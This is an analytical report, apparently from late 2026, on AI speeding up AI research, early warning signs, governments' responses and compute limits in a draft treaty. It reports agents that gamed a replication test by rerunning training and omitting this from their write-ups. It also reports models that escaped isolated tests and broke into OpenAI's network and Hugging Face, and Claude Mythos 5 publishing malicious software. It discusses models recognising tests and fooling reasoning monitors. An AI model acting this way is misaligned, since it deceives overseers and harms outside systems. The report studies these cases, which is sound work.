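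Choosing what to study, judging the results and waiting for experiments are all hard to automate, and AI also creates new work, because somebody has to check its claims. In Owen and Bye's test, agents tried to match a recent training technique. Two of them repeated almost identical training runs until chance made their methods look better, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. One write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and the other left them out. If such checking added 10 hours to the 24 in the example, the speed-up would drop from 4.2 to 2.9.

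The agents struggled to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them. Newer models that had apparently memorised the technique still failed to match it. But Owen and Bye think that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. The share of research that AI can't do is shrinking, though nobody has a good measure of how quickly.

### Researchers or compute

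Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why much faster researchers might produce only somewhat faster progress. A model's abilities depend on the compute used to train it and on how efficiently its software uses that compute. Researchers improve the software, but they need more compute to test their ideas.

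Economists describe a trade-off like this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs will yield. Thomas Kwa of METR uses one suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote Plan A. In Kwa (2026) it appears as roughly

speed of research = (speed of researchers)<sup>0.55</sup> × (compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

With the same chips, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research, and working 100 times as fast would make research only about 13 times as fast. Compute matters nearly as much as people do in this formula. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.6, about as much as making every researcher 2.5 times as fast.

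Anyone who uses this formula assumes that extra research effort can always make up for missing chips, though at a worsening rate. Erdil thinks a shortage of compute might prevent an intelligence explosion, and can reject that assumption. If testing each promising idea takes a certain amount of compute, research stops getting faster once there are more ideas than chips to test them on. Past experience can't easily settle the matter, because AI companies have usually added researchers and chips at the same time.

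### Timing programmers

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up coding is to time people with and without it. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, 16 developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much.

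METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first experiment.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Late 2025, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2 times |
| Late 2025, new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

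Both later intervals include zero, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish even a small gain. It probably also understates any gain. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided any job that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some AI enthusiasts refused to take part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each job had taken.

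*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall productivity gain at 6%, or about 20% after a rough correction for jobs and developers missing from the experiment. The correction uses deliberately generous assumptions, so correcting for selection may not be enough to turn a small gain into a large one. The experiment is good evidence about ordinary programming in late 2025, but the models have improved a great deal since then and open-source volunteers aren't AI researchers, so it is poor evidence about a leading AI company a year later.

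### Asking the staff

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In a survey, they estimated how much more they produced with AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was 4 times. (A geometric mean gives very high answers less weight than an ordinary average.) The AI Futures Project dates the survey to April 2026, but Kwa dates it to March and describes the 4 as a median.

People who answer such questions probably exaggerate. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median worker claimed that AI let them do tasks 3 times as fast but produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. The two measures can differ because someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard has little value. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they answered.

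Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of its measures. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and is confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees, who knew how badly people had judged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, so AI enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

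In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of an earlier and much smaller staff survey, objecting to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic was using the survey to argue that AI couldn't yet automate research, so a company can misuse this kind of evidence to play down a speed-up as well as to promote one.

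If the bias in workers' estimates of their gains stays constant, the trend may still be accurate. In METR's survey, the median worker recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and reported 2 times for March 2026. The excess over 1 therefore doubled about every seven months, somewhat slower than the five months in Kokotajlo's forecast. But the same people expected only 2.5 times by March 2027, which would mean that growth is already slowing, to a doubling time of about 20 months.

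### Eight times as much code

Companies also have records that don't depend on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their value.

Kwa estimated how much research as a whole gains when researchers write eight times as much code. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest production function gives a gain of a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The answer changes little if code is harder to substitute for other work. Extra code is then less useful, but researchers would have written that much only if coding had become enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for thinking.

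In its strictest form, the bottleneck argument assumes that each piece of research needs code and thought in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half the time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code, and an eightfold increase would be impossible. So either the bottleneck is less strict than that, or much of the new code is unnecessary.

Some of the extra code is surely padding. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase in code would shrink to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate for the researchers would fall to about 2. Engineers may also be writing code for fun, or building tools they hardly need. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 times, and says that others at METR disagree. By Greenblatt's formula, that gain makes research about 1.7 times as fast.

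### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These figures all describe people's work. METR has since tried to measure how fast the models themselves are improving. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a small team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

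METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a scale that combines many tests. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said the figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely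 to the tests than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal scores of unreleased models fit a faster pace better. The difference matters for forecasts because a single jump brings them forward by some months, whereas a faster pace keeps bringing them forward.

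METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Attributing 80% of the speed-up above a factor of 1 to AI gives an AI speed-up of about 1.7, the same figure Lifland and colleagues reached.

Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters more for forecasts than the doubling itself, but Anthropic redacted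 the analysis supporting it.

There is some reason to trust METR's judgement anyway. Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the investigators don't seem to have found what they hoped to find.

### A disputed factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which the company meets if it observes or expects AI to double its overall pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August put the gain from AI at less than double, but Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators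 in the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it by now. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected rather than on what current models had shown.

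The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless to a forecaster when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It mainly shows how much freedom a company has when it judges its own compliance with a rule it wrote.

Cotra argues that if training compute kept growing at its old rate, the doubling must have come entirely from faster improvements in software. If software used to supply half of all progress, it would have to advance 3 times as fast to double the total, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds. Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3 times, and assumes that compute for experiments matters as much as researchers do. Researchers would then have to work between 4 and 9 times as fast (the squares of 2 and 3).

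Even that may not be enough to sustain the new pace, because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and each further advance then takes more work. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers are now about 10 times as fast, as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Staff have informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

Cotra's estimate of 10 is four times Kwa's 2.5, and a few months of better models probably don't explain the whole gap. Kwa counted only help with coding. Cotra worked backwards from METR's result, so if the apparent doubling was really a factor of 1.3, or if luck or better data caused much of it, the estimate of 10 no longer holds. The staff reports are weak support because self-assessments of this kind have been too high before.

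### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation.

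The head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since sounded less cautious. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

The two statements could both be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in progress that wasn't accelerating. More frequent releases don't prove that progress is accelerating, since a company can divide the same progress into more launches. Something may also have changed between October and late November, but an executive's remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than an internal index.

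Public scores don't yet show which of the two companies' accounts is right. In November Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 on the capabilities index, 5 points above the previous best. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 5 points is about four months' progress at the old pace. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record a week later. The rise was faster than the trend, but two releases are too few to establish a new trend.

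Anthropic may be ahead of Google in using AI for research, but some of the difference could come from the indexes, because each company used its own. A point on such an index isn't a natural unit like a metre, and scores can rise faster because a company has started to train for the kinds of task in the tests. Current agents also do best at "well-specified tasks". Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on those and hardly any faster at choosing a research question, the step that would limit a fully automated laboratory.

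AI has probably begun to speed up research noticeably in at least one leading company. Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether the speed-up is growing. A constant twofold speed-up would halve the remaining wait, cutting Erdil's 14 years to 7 if he hadn't already allowed for it. The much shorter forecasts depend on the speed-up continuing to grow.

### Measurements that would settle it

Ordinary tests are becoming less useful for this purpose. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Ho proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research, named after O\*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. A task-by-task record could show whether the resistant 20% in the earlier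 example was shrinking, or whether AI was only getting faster at the other 80%.

METR has suggested improving its experiments with programmers by making them shorter, more intensive and better paid, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI, or by giving everyone the same fixed tasks. For surveys inside AI companies, it recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers rather than individual employees.

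An AI company could go further and experiment on its own research teams. It could choose at random which teams received each new internal model a month early, give every team the same amount of compute, and ask judges who didn't know which teams had the model to score the results. Repeating this with half the compute would test whether faster researchers can make up for having less compute, which is the main point on which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree. A company in a race has a reason not to withhold a new model from half its researchers for a month, so a regulator might have to require the experiment.

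The companies could also let one outside evaluator apply the same index to all their models, including unreleased ones, and record how much compute each model used. That would show whether Anthropic is unusual or only measures itself differently. It would also test whether progress compounds, which forecasts of human-level AI arriving soon rely on. If each better model speeds up work on the next, scores should rise at clearly more than twice the old rate during 2027. If AI coding tools gave researchers a single large boost, the rate should level off at about double, or fall back as the easy ideas run out.

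## Whether warning comes early enough to act on

Slow progress would help AI's opponents only if they noticed the danger while they still had time to act. De Garis thought they would, because incidents with half-capable machines would turn the public against AI and lead to a ban. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would make it socially acceptable to act as though AGI were near. In 2026 AI models broke into real companies' computers during tests, so events that year provide some evidence about both predictions.

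### Smoke without an alarm

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Latané and Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. People don't want to look panicky, so they act calm and then take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

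Yudkowsky expected many signs that human-level AI was approaching, but none that would work like a fire alarm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it too, so they won't look foolish for leaving.

One of his reasons is that a technology feels decades away to anyone who can't see how to build it, even when it is close. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Impressive results are also hard to interpret. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned at least as much about how easy chess was for a computer as about how far AI had come.

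Some leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was close only when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their own work no longer felt difficult, or when a machine's intelligence deeply impressed them. Yudkowsky objected that none of this would happen until AGI had more or less arrived.

He suggests a test for people who think there is an even chance of AGI within some number of years but feel too uncertain to support a policy. They imagine that everyone else gives the same odds and thinks the policy is right. If they would then be comfortable supporting it, other people's opinions were holding them back, rather than doubt about the date.

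In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to say whether future events will cause more alarm, but they think the world is unprepared to make use of them. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

### Signs of a runway

Levin and Maas hoped that researchers could build something like the alarm Yudkowsky thought impossible. It would detect when AI research had reached the "runway", the stage at which a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could reach AGI within several years. They proposed six kinds of evidence to look for, and today that evidence is mixed.

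| Sign that AI is on the runway | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers can list the sub-problems that remain | No. They still disagree about what is missing. |
| Developers know what more compute or data will achieve | Partly. Test scores rise fairly steadily, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities. |
| Progress depends on money more than on rare insight | Largely, to judge by what companies spend. |
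| Several approaches are available if one fails | Yes, though most of the money is behind one of them. |
| Researchers can test ideas quickly | Yes for problems with a score, no for open-ended research. |
| Companies and governments suddenly change how they behave | Yes. |

The last sign is the easiest for outsiders to see, but it can mislead. From 1983 to 1993, the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on a programme that Levin and Maas regard as an early attempt at AGI. The agency had wrongly concluded that the problem was ready for large-scale engineering.

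The people who want to build AGI would also see any reliable sign that it is near. Levin and Maas think governments find it easy to support cooperation while AGI seems remote, because they have little to gain by abandoning it. Once a government believes that a sprint to build AGI would succeed, it will assume that its rivals can sprint too, and may start at once for fear of coming second. A warning clear enough to unite the opponents of AI could therefore leave them less time to stop it.

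### The break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had designed many of the tests to keep the AI agents separate and offline. The agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" because no person had directed the agents to do it.

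OpenAI had earlier warnings, but didn't understand them:

- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 5 July, security staff dealt with an outage the agents had caused. Their repairs happened to delete the messages, and testing resumed.
- From 10 to 12 July, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in.
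- On 20 July, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its staff had first seen in May, even though it owned the models and had their written reasoning. The managers who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

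Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and on 30 July disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. In all four, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

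Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were attacking a simulation. After further study, it concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real, and it called the behaviour misaligned. Its checks before release "did not warn us" of anything so severe. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), British government testers reported another case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after they had deliberately given it internet access.

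These machines resemble the ones de Garis described, since they were capable enough to do harm but not to escape control. But people could also dispute whether the incidents were a warning, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises they were given, so a sceptic can blame badly isolated tests. OpenAI, though, took its case seriously enough to lock away the model mainly responsible and delay its most advanced training runs.

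### What governments did

American officials had begun to worry before the public knew of any of these break-ins. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change after that announcement in what Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing fears about AI and national security, said and did. Even this warning was debatable, since Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but no clear practical gain in finding them.

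On 2 June, Donald Trump signed an executive order directing security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and a system through which developers can volunteer unreleased models for review (Reddy, *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Officials soon went further. The Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) calls "chaotic". Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In late June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at first to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

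The administration reportedly finished its review system in August but didn't publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the system voluntary "in name only".

On 29 September the White House issued a second order and announced an accord with AI companies. The vice-president praised cooperation over regulation (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump also created a task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), and by mid-October the task force was telling companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In December six companies promised to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January.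 The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

Congress has drafted many AI bills but passed none of them. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bernie Sanders wanted the Senate to ban superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect his proposal or two rival ones to advance.

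Three more ambitious bills had been proposed by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government testers inside AI companies to examine models before internal use, and let officials limit how fast capabilities grew. One Republican supports it, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

Diplomacy has produced less. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks (CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI*, 2026). After they met again in November, the American treasury secretary said the two had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement. In a statement from his office on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked all countries to agree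 that humans must keep control of AI.

| Response | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| June executive order | Federal agencies; developers take part voluntarily, at least on paper |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Anthropic, for 19 days |
| Accord and December deadlines | Nobody by law |
| Frontier AI bills in Congress | Nobody unless they pass |
| Trump and Xi's talks | Nobody |
| Burnham's call | Nobody |

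Only the export controls legally forced a developer to do something, and they restricted who could use finished models, leaving Anthropic free to train stronger ones. De Garis expected the public and governments to need 5 to 10 years to mobilise. Washington first intervened within about two months of the Mythos announcement, but it has so far not gone as far as he expected, since it has not banned or capped the development of stronger models.

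### What the public noticed

An October AP-NORC poll found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (cited by Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown.

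These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that people are too embarrassed to express alarm. But Yudkowsky allowed that blatant signs might make it respectable to predict AGI soon "very soon before the end", so today's openness counts against him only if AGI is still far off. His case is stronger on whether experts will agree. They still disagree by decades about the date, and when AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang and Yann LeCun drew opposite conclusions from it.

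Public alarm may also have little to do with the danger. According to Fortune (2026), an insider's warning of an AI apocalypse spread widely in 2026, whereas the departures of Geoffrey Hinton from Google in 2023 and two senior researchers from OpenAI in 2024 had much less effect. It attributes the difference to a public backlash that had grown since then, much of it against data centres. Yudkowsky had predicted that any general panic would be well timed only by coincidence. A campaign against data centres could still slow AI by limiting compute, but it might peak years too early or fade just as systems became dangerous.

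In August, Kokotajlo and his colleagues called their forecast of public attention the largest error in *AI 2027*. But AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure attention. People can tell a pollster that AI worries them and still vote on other issues, so high concern in polls doesn't guarantee a law.

### What keeps the danger out of sight

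An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release led the attack on Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's four cases also involved an internal model. Rules that apply when a company releases a product wouldn't cover either model, although a dangerous system would probably run inside a laboratory first. Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose what happens inside their laboratories, and Anthropic itself didn't know about its January case until August.

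Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, makes tests less informative because a model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment test in 96% of cases.

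The opposite mistake is dangerous too. Mythos 5 once treated the real internet as a simulation, and when Anthropic later recreated the situation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, but always after saying that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic can't be sure what they would do on the real internet. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the original incident because it would have accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real.

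Secrecy between states makes warning signs even harder to see. CNAS warns that AGI's arrival might not be a distinct or observable event. It advises the United States to track the inputs that AGI needs, raise the subject with China, prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first, and rehearse how to stop China from building it. Such advice gives China good reason to hide its progress. The American government's test of models' hacking ability is classified, so the public may never learn that a model has passed an important threshold.

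### Two Moonshots

The Two Moonshots exercise, which RAND ran six times, shows how people might handle this uncertainty. Participants had to judge two claims before advising the president. According to the scenario's intelligence reports, China meant to spend $200 billion and reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company seeking government help said it had already passed a threshold it regarded as AGI.

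Participants' views of how much time was left depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Some wanted action so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those most afraid of falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

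Everyone received the same warning, but they responded to it in opposite ways. The scenario was also simpler than a real crisis would be, because the company openly announced its result. A government might instead have to infer the result from rumours, electricity use and unexplained chip purchases.

### How to tell whether warning works

A warning comes early enough if people can understand it, agree on a response and carry it out before a dangerous system arrives. Suppose it takes two months to understand an incident, as it did at OpenAI. If Congress then took a year to pass the SAFE AI Act, most of the law would take effect 18 months after passage, which is 32 months after the first sign. If the first sign came in late May 2026, that would be late January 2029.

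Kokotajlo's August estimates put superintelligence in spring 2029, which would leave a few months to enforce the law. His group's faster November forecast might leave none, while Erdil's median estimate for full automation would leave about 11 years. The bill's emergency powers to halt dangerous models would start almost immediately after it passed. Officials could have those powers after 14 months, in July 2027, but they would have to recognise an emergency to use them.

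Agreeing on a trigger in advance would save time. A law could name a measurable event, such as a model entering an outside system without permission, and require the company to stop training the model's successor until independent investigators had reported. This wouldn't require agreement on when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky complained in 2017 that no one had described a convincing alarm, how much time it would leave, or what work should begin when it went off. A written trigger would define the alarm and the response, but it wouldn't show how much time was left.

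Regulators could also test how quickly a company recognises a misbehaving model. They could have a small team secretly make an internal model misbehave in a harmless way, then count the days until the company's monitors noticed and the right managers understood. Drills without misbehaviour would show how often the monitors raised false alarms, which matters because staff who hear too many will start to ignore alarms.

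The best evidence that warning can come early enough would be a case in which an outside auditor found a serious problem in an unreleased model and the government stopped work on it before anything went wrong. If another break-in like July's leads only to more voluntary pledges, that will support what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure, that institutions that have ignored an obvious danger seldom become competent after the next shock. Officials who had dismissed the danger changed their minds within weeks in 2026, but the only binding restriction they have placed on a developer so far lasted 19 days.

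## How much delay a ban or an attack buys

The delay from a ban, a voluntary pause or an attack has to last until somebody solves the problem it guards against. How long it lasts depends largely on what work continues in the meantime.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

A ban on large training runs limits how much compute a developer may use, but the danger depends on what the developer can build with it, and researchers keep finding methods that need less compute. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors who want to catch every project that could reach that level have to look for groups of chips about a third as large as the year before.

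Suppose a dangerous system would take 100,000 of today's chips. That is about a fifteenth of the capacity of the largest known data centre, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. The number needed falls by a factor of three each year, so after t years it is 100,000 / 3<sup>t</sup>.

| Years from now | Chips needed | Price at $31,250 each |
|---|---|---|
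| 0 | 100,000 | $3.1 billion |
| 1 | 33,000 | $1 billion |
| 3 | 3,700 | $116 million |
| 5 | 410 | $13 million |
| 8 | 15 | $480,000 |
| 10 | 2 | $53,000 |

A government could easily miss 410 chips, though it could hardly miss 100,000. By year eight the number needed falls below 16, the most chips that the draft treaty lets anyone keep together outside a monitored site. The treaty's ceiling on training runs has the same weakness. To keep capping AI at the same level of ability, governments would have to lower the ceiling from 10<sup>24</sup> operations to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five years, which is in the range where the treaty requires no approval.

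Chips also get cheaper. According to Epoch AI, a dollar has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If that continued alongside the threefold yearly improvement in methods, the $3.1 billion project would cost about $1.8 million after five years and $1,000 after ten. This is a good reason for the draft treaty to stop work on more efficient AI chips.

### Why the draft treaty restricts research

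Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to make a limit last. If the threefold trend continued, home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

If the computation needed fell steadily, governments would have time to tighten the limit, but a sudden discovery might not give them that time. The transformer design alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Somebody might also find an approach to AI that doesn't need many chips, and then counting chips would offer no protection.

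A research ban doesn't have to stop all progress to be useful, as a simple formula shows. Let K be the factor by which a secret project falls short of the compute it needs, and g the factor by which methods improve each year. The limit then holds for

log K / log g

years. If the project has a thousandth of what it needs and methods improve threefold a year, the limit holds for a little over six years. If a research ban cut the improvement to 26% a year, it would hold for 30. Finding and removing half of the project's chips would add only about eight months at the threefold rate, so over a long period slowing the research matters much more than finding a few more chips.

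### Whether the figure is really three

The threefold estimate is near the low end of the recent range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year, though one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds 5 times a year using one family of Meta's LLaMA models and 4 times using another, but the second estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 10, where 1 would mean that methods aren't improving.

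Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The range is wide because companies seldom publish how much compute they use. The guess is also meant to include the later stages of training, which most earlier estimates captured badly.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the most alarming estimate, that the compute needed for a given ability may halve every two months.

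| Source of the estimate | Yearly improvement | Time for 100,000 chips to shrink to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 3 times | 8 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4 to 5 times | 5 to 6 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 4 years |
| MIRI's catch-up estimate | 60 times | 2 years |

The last row tracks the resources developers need to match an ability that some model already has, rather than to advance the frontier. They can sometimes match it by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's output. In one early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's ability with about 3% of the training compute. But distillation doesn't take a developer beyond the best model available to copy.

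The right rate may therefore depend on when the ban starts. If nobody has yet built a dangerous system, a secret project has to make the discoveries itself, and the lower figures are more relevant. If one already exists and its outputs or methods have leaked, the limit might hold for only two years. That strengthens MIRI's case for acting before the first such system exists.

Progress may also have sped up since most of these estimates were made. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict the company's own code. Their log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also lower log-perplexity, so the result doesn't mean that methods are improving seven times faster,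 but it does make it risky to base a treaty on the figure of 3.

### Whether scarce compute slows the research

All these estimates come from a period when developers were using much more compute each year. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold annually since 2020. A ban would end that growth, and some evidence suggests that researchers would then find better methods more slowly.

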